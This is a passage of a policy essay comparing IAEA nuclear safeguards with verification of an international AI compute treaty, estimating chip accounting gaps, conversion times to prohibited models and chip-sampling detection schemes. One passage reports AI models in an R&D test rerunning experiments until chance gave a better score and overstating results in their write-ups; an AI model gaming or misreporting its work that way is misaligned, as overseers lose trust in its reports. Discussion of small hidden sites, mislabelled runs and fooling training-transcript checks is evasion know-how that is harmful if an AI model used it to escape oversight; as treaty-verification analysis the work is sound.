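| AI chips | Yes, for advanced chips | Yes, by counting | Yes, until they fail | Weakens as algorithms and chips improve |
| Training compute | Yes, in large amounts | During the run or from records | No | Weakens as algorithms improve |
| Model weights | No, once a copy is available | File size yes, capability only by testing | No | Direct, since the weights are the core of the model |

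Chips resemble the centrifuges in an enrichment programme, which provide capacity. Compute resembles separative work, which the centrifuges do over time. Model weights resemble the enriched uranium that comes out. IAEA inspectors concentrate on the uranium, but in AI the weights are the hardest of the three to track.

The reason is that model weights can be copied. Material accountancy works because anything a state removes is missing from where it was. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance and even daily inspections of the file would not reveal a second copy in another country. A developer can secure its weights and record who has access to them, but once a copy gets out, no inspection can establish how many exist. These controls don't apply to models that companies publish for download.

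Compute doesn't multiply in this way, but using it leaves no material that inspectors can weigh. After a training run, they would have to rely on logs or measurements made during the run, or repeat parts of it. A developer could also split a run across several sites or mislabel it.

Chips are the best candidate because they are physical objects with serial numbers. In one respect they are easier to account for than plutonium solution, since counting them involves no measurement error, and inspectors could check large stores by random sampling. A number of chips is only a rate, however, so it has to be multiplied by time. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a plausible figure for training, it does about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Reaching the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft agreement would then take

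10^24 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

Under that draft, the nearest AI counterpart to the SQ is therefore about 29,000 H100-days, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about a month or 10,000 for about three days. The monitoring limit of 16 chips looks very cautious by comparison, because 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

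This quantity would not stay fixed for long, because better algorithms and data let the same compute produce a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. Better design has also reduced the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but the physics of chain reactions sets a minimum, and the IAEA has kept the same value for half a century. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to reach a given capability.

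The draft lets governments change the thresholds later. It also restricts research into better algorithms, whereas the IAEA has never had to limit anyone's knowledge of physics to keep the SQ valid. The research restrictions would slow the drift, but inspectors would then have to verify what people are working on as well as how they use their chips.

### Chips without a known owner

Nobody yet keeps accounts of AI chips the way states do for nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten report the best public estimate, which comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million (22%) include 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million with other owners, some of which are known smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million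 (5%) unaccounted for.

These shares compare very poorly with the IAEA's standards for material unaccounted for (MUF), which allow an uncertainty of 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 1% at a reprocessing plant, but MUF covers only material that an operator has already declared and measured. No government or company has to declare its chips to an international inspectorate, so most of the gap reflects missing paperwork. If states declared all their chips and let inspectors count them, the gap could shrink quickly, and any chips still unaccounted for would be far more suspicious than a few kilograms of plutonium in a reprocessing plant's pipes.

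The comparison is also too favourable in one way, because knowing who owns a chip does not tell an inspector where it is. Epoch AI has identified large data centres housing about 15% of the chips. It looked only for big sites that outsiders could verify, so a government search would find more.

Even 5% would be a large amount. If the missing million chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes. They almost certainly have many owners in many places, so nobody could use them all at once. But 1,000 of them in a single building could do the same work in a month.

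### The enforcement breaking point

A hidden building of that size would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or the equivalent facility size, at which the policy stops working. They apply the idea to preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden facilities. Finding hidden facilities fails first as the threshold falls. The table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the time each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, under the assumptions above.

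| H100s or equivalent | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9–10 months |

Satellites can usually detect the largest of these sites. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are less useful for finding small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner hides it. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do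 better.

The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is therefore already hard to enforce. A site with 1,000 chips, well below the size that satellites reliably detect, could exceed it in a month. The same site would need more than 70 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 is much easier to enforce now, but it allows much more capable models. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower it to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Each reduction would allow smaller sites to exceed the limit, eventually including sites too small for inspectors to find.

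Controlling new chips is more promising. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could stop production as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this approach to keep working at lower thresholds, though they leave out consumer graphics chips, political resistance and how rival governments would check each other.

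If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement. A hidden stock of these older chips would shrink as they failed, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. But better algorithms would let the surviving chips train more capable models, so the stock could still become more dangerous.

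## Estimating the conversion time from a warning-level to a prohibited AI model

The third premise of the buffer argument is that conversion takes a minimum time and that experts can estimate it. For high enriched uranium or plutonium already in metal form, the IAEA estimates 7–10 days, and the making of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima roughly supports that figure. For AI, simple arithmetic gives the time for some routes from a permitted model to a prohibited one. The time for other routes depends on how quickly researchers find better methods, which is much harder to estimate.

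### A fully prepared developer

The AI conversion time, from a warning-level model to a prohibited one, is for a prepared developer. The IAEA's assumptions about states suggest what "prepared" should mean:

- the developer has already installed, powered and connected the chips it needs
- it has collected the data, tested the code and hired the staff
- it has rehearsed the method on small models, much as a state might practise with dummy components

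The conversion time runs from when the developer starts work on the permitted model until the weights of a prohibited one exist. It excludes the time spent buying chips, inventing the method, and testing and releasing the result. An agreement could define the prohibited level by capability, harm or compute. The examples below use compute because it converts directly into days.

Assuming that a rehearsed process will work the first time is riskier for AI than for metalwork. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey by Anson Ho, quotes an OpenAI researcher on software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A real developer might need several attempts at full scale. The assumption therefore makes the estimate shorter than most real conversion times, as the IAEA's assumptions do.

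A developer could take five main routes:

- further training with existing methods
- reinforcement learning and other post-training
- better tools around the model, such as software that lets it run code or think for longer
- removal of safeguards
- research sped up by AI, which finds more efficient methods

Removing a model's safeguards can quickly give users abilities that the developer had blocked, although the model itself gains no new ones. Inspectors should therefore judge a model as if it had no safeguards.

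### Further training

Further training is the easiest route to time because chips work at a known speed:

*T* = *F* / (*N* × *s* × *u*)

Here *T* is the time in seconds, *F* is the number of FLOP still needed, *N* is the number of chips and *s* is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second. The utilisation, *u*, is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice.

Suppose a developer still needs 10^26 FLOP and has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, with a utilisation of 40%. The time is

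10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it is about 29 days. If the developer then finds an algorithm that needs only a tenth of the compute, *F* falls to 10^25 and every time falls by a factor of ten:

| Chips | Existing methods | After a tenfold algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
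| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as ten times as many chips. Inspectors can count chips but cannot see an algorithm from outside the building. The shortest times in the table are probably too short, because chips fail during large runs and have to wait for data from one another.

A permitted model gives its developer less of a head start on further training than reactor fuel gives a state on enrichment. The supplier of uranium enriched to 4% has already done at least two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb, while a model at the warning level has had only a tenth of the prohibited compute. If the developer can continue from that model instead of starting again, 100,000 chips need 26 days instead of 29. Lowering the warning level to a hundredth of the prohibited compute would add less than three days. The conversion time for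 further training therefore depends mainly on the number of chips, and hardly at all on where an agreement puts its warning level.

Without limits on chips, the larger developers would also keep getting faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

### How quickly algorithms improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put this factor at roughly 2–6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the price of running models instead of the cost of training them. The price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5–10 a year, or about 3 after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

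More recent estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2–50, counting all training compute including post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives about 60, which means the compute needed halves every two months. MIRI is also behind the draft agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The differences are large enough to change the conversion time completely. The table takes a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today and works out how long the same capability would take to reach a year from now:

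| Yearly gain | Time to a tenfold gain | 10,000 chips, in one year | 100,000 chips, in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 96 days | 10 days |
| 10× | 12 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 days | 12 hours |

The estimates vary so much partly because there are few data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of about 240 million (5^12) in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against treating the difference between two such models as an algorithmic improvement. Ho also acknowledges a criticism that his own earlier model might overstate growth by as much as a factor of nine, because it treated all companies' software as equally good.

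Some of the measured progress would also not help the first developer to approach a prohibited level. One way to save compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and if an agreement is working, no prohibited model exists. The lower estimates are therefore more relevant to the first crossing, and the higher ones to later crossings, because anyone who could copy from a prohibited model would need far less compute than its creator did.

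Some innovations help large models much more than small ones, which further complicates the estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern designs with older ones at various sizes. An earlier estimate had put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the paper suggests that it might be only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run. At the scale of leading models in 2023, the switch to the transformer design alone accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

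This would help an agreement, because if better algorithms help mainly at large scale, a cap on compute also limits how much anyone can gain from them, and small hidden sites benefit least. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results at 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks this is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Developers can improve their data without building anything an inspector could see.

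*The Closing Window* (2026) uses the full range of estimates, from 3 to 60 a year. It concludes that if progress continued, compute rules would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Post-training and better tools

Post-training can be much faster than further training. Researchers compare the two using an improvement's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the model would have needed to do as well without it. In an example from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an algorithm with a gain of 2 lets a developer reach the same loss with half the compute.

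Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to post-training in 2023. According to Ho's survey, their rough calculations usually gave gains of 5–30 for individual innovations. These gains do not simply multiply when a developer combines several methods, because two methods may fix the same weakness.

The most important later innovation was reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, assuming that o1 was GPT-4o with reasoning training added. Ho and his co-author Arden Berg fitted a curve relating the training compute of earlier GPT models to their test scores, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would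 have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Ho and Berg think the extra training that produced the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% of the compute used to train the models they started from. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 20% is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips could do that in 6 days and 100,000 chips in 14 hours. Reaching the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP by ordinary further training would take 260 days with 10,000 chips or 26 days with 100,000.

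Those times are too short for most real cases. During reinforcement learning the model must write long answers before it can learn from them, which probably lowers utilisation. At 10% utilisation the same work takes 23 days on 10,000 chips and a little over 2 days on 100,000. Companies have also put much more compute into post-training since then. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model. If a developer had to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original 10^25 FLOP run, it would need about four months with 10,000 chips, or 12 days with 100,000.

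The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined. The largest gains came in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A conversion time estimated from mathematics benchmarks might therefore be too short for a prohibited capability whose results are harder to check, such as planning a long laboratory project.

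Part of the improvement required no training. In a similar comparison of two Claude models, about half of the gain came from letting the model think longer during use. A developer with a finished reasoning model can raise its thinking limit at once, or connect it to better tools within days, so the conversion time for a model just below the prohibited level could be close to zero. An agreement can deal with this by having inspectors test models with more thinking time and better tools than their developers normally give them. Developers would then have to close the remaining gap to the prohibited level through training.

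### What trends in capability add

Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, so it is worth checking these times against a direct measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the results for several leading models:

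| Model | Release | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | – | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the length of tasks that AI models can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If an agreement set its prohibited level at four times the task length of its warning level, the gap would be two doublings, or 8–14 months.

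This is the normal pace of an industry that has to buy chips, invent methods and prepare products, so a prepared developer could move much faster. Even in normal development, some steps have been faster. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. A worst-case estimate should use the fastest observed step rather than the average.

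The pace has also changed over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of capability. On three, including METR's task length, the best fit had separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, which may be why recent training methods helped less.

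Public models may also lag behind the models companies have internally. Of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. A trend line based on release dates would then place each advance later than it happened.

### How much AI is speeding up its own development

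Research sped up by AI can make better methods available sooner, though it does not make chips faster. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

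Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used Anthropic's capability index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

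*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so as not to help other developers, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. That result may be compatible with an acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's unreleased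 models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old pace. On this evidence, a moderate acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but its size is uncertain and it may not apply to other companies.

If algorithmic progress also doubled in speed, a tenfold gain that used to take a year would take six months. A developer would do this research before the conversion began, just as a state would build a reprocessing plant before diverting any fuel. AI therefore shortens the preparation first. Once the new method is ready, the conversion also takes less time because the developer needs less compute for the same result.

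AI cannot yet do all of that research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

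Neither model succeeded. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training slower. With training time held equal and rule-breaking improvements excluded, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

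Knowing the human method was not enough either. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the published paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. However, the test covers a single innovation and a small budget, and it does not measure how much the same models help human researchers, which METR looked at.

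Tadepalli modelled whether the acceleration could sustain itself over a longer period with a fixed number of chips and researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if two things each improve fast enough to have a "return" above 1: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of research it gets from each unit of compute. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for research per unit of compute (0.45–2.52).

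Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The result depended mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, on which the estimates above disagree widely. The acceleration never sustained itself when that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, but did so 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could stop the acceleration. Ho leans towards thinking compute will be a strong bottleneck. If it is not, an official estimate of the conversion time could be out of date before governments agree on it.

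### Buffers that companies have written down

AI companies have already had to decide how far a model might advance between tests. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It wanted a safety buffer larger than the interval between tests, so that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between them. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which a measure of training compute would miss.

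Google DeepMind gave similar reasons in 2024 for aiming to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

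A buffer in effective compute gives a different amount of time to each developer. Suppose the danger level is 10^26 FLOP and a training run has reached the last test before it. The time left is:

| Increase between tests | Time left with 10,000 chips | Time left with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 145 days | 14 days |
| 4× | 217 days | 22 days |
| 6× | 241 days | 24 days |

Tripling the buffer from 2× to 6× adds only ten days for the developer with 100,000 chips.

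Reasoning training then produced a roughly tenfold gain, more than any of these buffers. Anthropic's policy had included an estimate that post-training adds a factor of 3 a year, which Ho describes as informal and unexplained. At that rate, three months would add a factor of only 1.3. The companies' buffers were reasonable for steady progress but too small for a new method like this. The tests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind scheduled every three or six months could still have detected the change afterwards, since they did not depend on compute.

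A warning can also come late when a company has a threshold and applies it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is longer than most of the times calculated above for a developer with 100,000 chips.

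### An illustrative table

The IAEA lists conversion times by starting material. The table below does the same for AI models, but its figures are illustrations made for this comparison, and no official body has adopted them. It assumes the prohibited level is equivalent to 10^26 FLOP with existing methods. Unlike the IAEA's table, it has separate columns for different capacities, because a single range would hide the largest source of variation.

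| Starting point | Route | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at a tenth of the prohibited compute | Further training, existing methods | 9 months | 4 weeks | Medium |
| The same, with a rehearsed algorithm ten times as efficient | New training run | 4 weeks | 3 days | Low |
| Model at a tenth of the prohibited compute | Reinforcement learning worth a tenfold gain | 1 week – 4 months | 1 day – 2 weeks | Low |
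| Model just below the prohibited level | Better tools or longer thinking | Hours – weeks | Hours – weeks | Medium |
| Model at a tenth of the prohibited compute, with no method ready | AI-assisted research to find a tenfold gain | 4–40 months | 4–40 months | Low |

Confidence in the estimate for further training is medium because the arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP is the right figure for any particular capability. For reinforcement learning, both the compute and the size of the gain are uncertain. The entry for better tools is based on evidence that models improve with more time to think, and its range is in weeks to allow time for building new software.

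The last row does not follow the IAEA's rule that the developer has finished preparing, so it is not strictly a conversion time. It uses Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, a factor of 2–50 a year, and allows for the pace to double. It leaves out the training run that would follow.

The AI conversion time is the shortest plausible time by any route, so for a prepared developer with 100,000 chips and a model at a tenth of the prohibited level, it is about a day to two weeks if the reinforcement learning works as assumed. This is close to the IAEA's range for plutonium metal rather than its range for low enriched uranium. With 10,000 chips, the conversion time is between a week and four months.

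An agreement could lengthen these times by limiting how many chips one developer can use, which would slow every kind of training in proportion. It could also lower the warning level. As the earlier calculation showed, this adds little time against further training, but it helps against methods that need less compute. A tenfold gain would bring a model at a tenth of the prohibited level up to that level, but would leave a model that started at a hundredth still a factor of ten below it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already has a hundredfold gap, since it monitors training from 10^22 FLOP and bans it above 10^24. That gap also matches the top of Epoch AI's range for reasoning training.

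### Can anyone estimate a time to an unknown end point?

A sudden jump in capability could make estimating the conversion time pointless. If one training run takes a developer from below the warning level to above the prohibited level, no warning-level model ever exists to prompt closer monitoring. The arrival of reasoning models showed that sudden jumps happen. IFP worries that automated research could bring weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity.

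Sudden jumps in capability make it harder to tell how close a model is to the prohibited level, but the developer still has to carry out the training. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 chips, however abruptly the dangerous ability appears. Inspectors who can see the run could require tests partway through. A jump that comes from a new tool or from post-training that uses little compute is much more dangerous to the agreement, because inspectors may have only hours or days of activity to detect.

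Tests may also understate what a model can do, so a developer may believe its model is still a tenth of the way short of the prohibited level when it has already reached it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on public models, reports that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An estimated conversion time of two weeks is of little use if the estimate of the model's current capabilities is off by more than two weeks of progress. Nuclear inspectors make measurement errors too, but more skilful testing will not reveal that a sample of reactor fuel is weapon-grade.

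The most serious objection is that nobody has yet seen a developer go from a warning-level model to a prohibited one. Cochran could test the IAEA's estimate for metal against what Los Alamos did in 1945. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a conversion between two lower levels. Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet four months later, in February 2025. Ho and Berg think it plausible that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added, and they estimate a gain of around 10.

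Four months is only an indirect measure of the conversion time, because Anthropic may have started before October and also had to develop the method, test the model and prepare it for customers. A prepared developer would skip most of that work, so the case fits the estimate of days to months for reinforcement learning but does not narrow it. Companies have the dates and compute figures for many such steps, and inspectors could make much better estimates if they saw those records. However, the records would not show whether the last step, to a level nobody has reached, takes as long as the earlier ones.

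The IAEA used SAGSI's provisional figures despite their uncertainty. They gave a conversion time that few governments could beat, without predicting how long any particular government would take. AI experts could similarly set a worst-case bound on conversion time, using the largest gain observed from a new method and the number of chips a developer is known to have.

This defence works well for further training, where the chips set a limit that preparation cannot remove. It works less well for the other routes, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling and has no known minimum. A cautious bound can also be too short to be useful for planning. If every large developer counts as a day away from a prohibited model, inspectors cannot tell which to visit first. The estimate would also need frequent revision. At Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, the time for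 further training on a fixed number of chips halves about every three and a half months, whereas the IAEA has kept the same figures for metal since the 1970s.

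## Fitting detection and response inside a shrinking AI conversion time

The last two premises of the buffer argument are that inspectors can find a violation before conversion ends and that other parties can respond in the time left. For a prepared developer with 100,000 chips and a model at a tenth of the prohibited level, the AI conversion time may be between a day and two weeks. The IAEA's shortest timeliness goal is a month. Inspectors would therefore have to detect AI violations much faster than the IAEA aims to detect nuclear ones, or governments would have to slow conversion.

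### Sampling chips for traces of a forbidden run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for finding forbidden training runs by checking a random sample of chips. (Chinchilla was a language model of 2022.) It has three parts:

- Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments.
- The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate weights, that accounts for every saved copy.
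- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so inspectors know which chips a developer owns.

A large run spreads a model over many chips, and each chip holds a piece of the weights. One piece can identify the whole run, because it would be extremely hard to find other data and settings that produce the same numbers. Inspectors therefore need to find only one of the chips involved. The number they have to check in each monitoring period is

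*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × *T*m / *T*

where

*q* = *H* / (*a* × *T* × *N*) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*m)).

The symbols are:

- *p*, the probability of detection that inspectors want
- *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and saved a copy of its weights
- *H*, the size of the forbidden run in FLOP
- *a*, the FLOP that one chip can do in a day
- *T*, the length of the run in days
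- *N*, the number of chips the developer owns
- *f*, the average number of copies a chip saves per day
- *T*m, the monitoring period in days

The first part of *q* is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs. The second part is the chance that a chip saved at least one copy during the monitoring period.

One row of Shavit's table is for a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An H100 can do 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day at full speed, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, that is 0.314% of them. Each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so the chance of at least one copy in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Multiplying the two gives *q* = 0.298%. For a 90% chance of detection,

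*s* = [ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298)] × 30 / 365 ≈ 63.

Inspectors would check 64 chips (rounded up) every 30 days, or about 770 a year, which is less than 1% of the stock. A run 13 times larger would need only 60 checks a year because it would use more chips.

A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With half the chips, the run takes twice as long, so inspectors get twice as many chances to find it. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer improves the odds of evasion by less than 5%.

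Shavit assumed a worldwide total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere would then take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the compute limit. Epoch AI now counts roughly 20 million advanced chips. If they were all as fast as H100s, enforcing the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.5 million checks a year and 1,500 inspectors. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would take about 1,500 checks a year, which two inspectors could do.

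### Evidence that arrives after the model

The 30 days in Shavit's scheme start when the training run ends. A saved copy counts as evidence only if the run had passed the limit when the chip saved it, so the forbidden model exists before anyone can detect it. In the buffer condition, *D* is therefore always longer than *C*. The scheme may still deter a developer who fears punishment, but it cannot stop the first violation.

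Shavit proposes setting the sampling threshold well below the legal limit and sampling continuously, so that inspectors can catch a run before it reaches the limit. This could work for runs that last months. Fast runs are also easy to find by sampling, because they use so many chips. If a developer puts 10,000 of its 100,000 chips into a run, and inspectors sample three days after the run passes the sampling threshold, they would need to check only 88 chips for a 90% chance of finding it.

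Inspectors would have to collect and interpret the evidence within days. Shavit suggests that chips could send a coded fingerprint of each saved copy of the model to a central server, which would be much faster than a visit. But a 14-hour burst of reinforcement learning could be over before anyone compared the fingerprint with a training transcript.

The transcripts are the least developed part of the scheme. Inspectors cannot check a transcript by repeating the whole training run, because that would take as much computation as the original, and small hardware errors mean two runs never match exactly. They could repeat a few segments, but researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of this test. Shavit leaves finding a secure method as an open problem. In the meantime, developers could commit to their data and settings before training starts, and inspectors could keep some of their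 tests secret, as the IAEA does.

The scheme also has gaps in its coverage. The same chips can run climate models and other scientific software, and the firmware cannot reliably detect training, so developers would have to exempt some chips. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The scheme does not cover small training runs on consumer hardware or copies of a finished model. Random sampling cannot find chips missing from the register, and Epoch AI could not trace about a fifth of the world's stock to a specific owner.

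### What has changed since 2023

Shavit assumed that the most dangerous models would still need the largest training runs. Reasoning training has weakened that assumption because it can give a tenfold gain for less than a fifth of the original compute. Inspectors who look only for very large runs could miss this training. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore sets a separate, lower limit on post-training.

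Some newer proposals rely more on having people or records in place during a training run than on reconstructing it afterwards. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would let developers train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has begun working with such evaluators.

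An embedded evaluator can ask what a run is for, notice a new training method and report within a day. That could shorten *D* far more than a larger sample of chips would. But evaluators see only the sites they can enter, and a government that wanted to cheat could use another building. Sampling and chip tracking would still be necessary to check for one.

### Catch-up time between two rivals

None of this determines how quickly inspectors must find a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to calculate that time for an agreement between two countries, one leading in AI and the other following. Both agree to stop improving their models, but the follower may secretly continue.

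The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Let *G* be the gap in capability when the leader stops, *r* the follower's own research speed and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. After *t* months the gap is

(*G* + *r*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *r*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

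*T** = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*r*.

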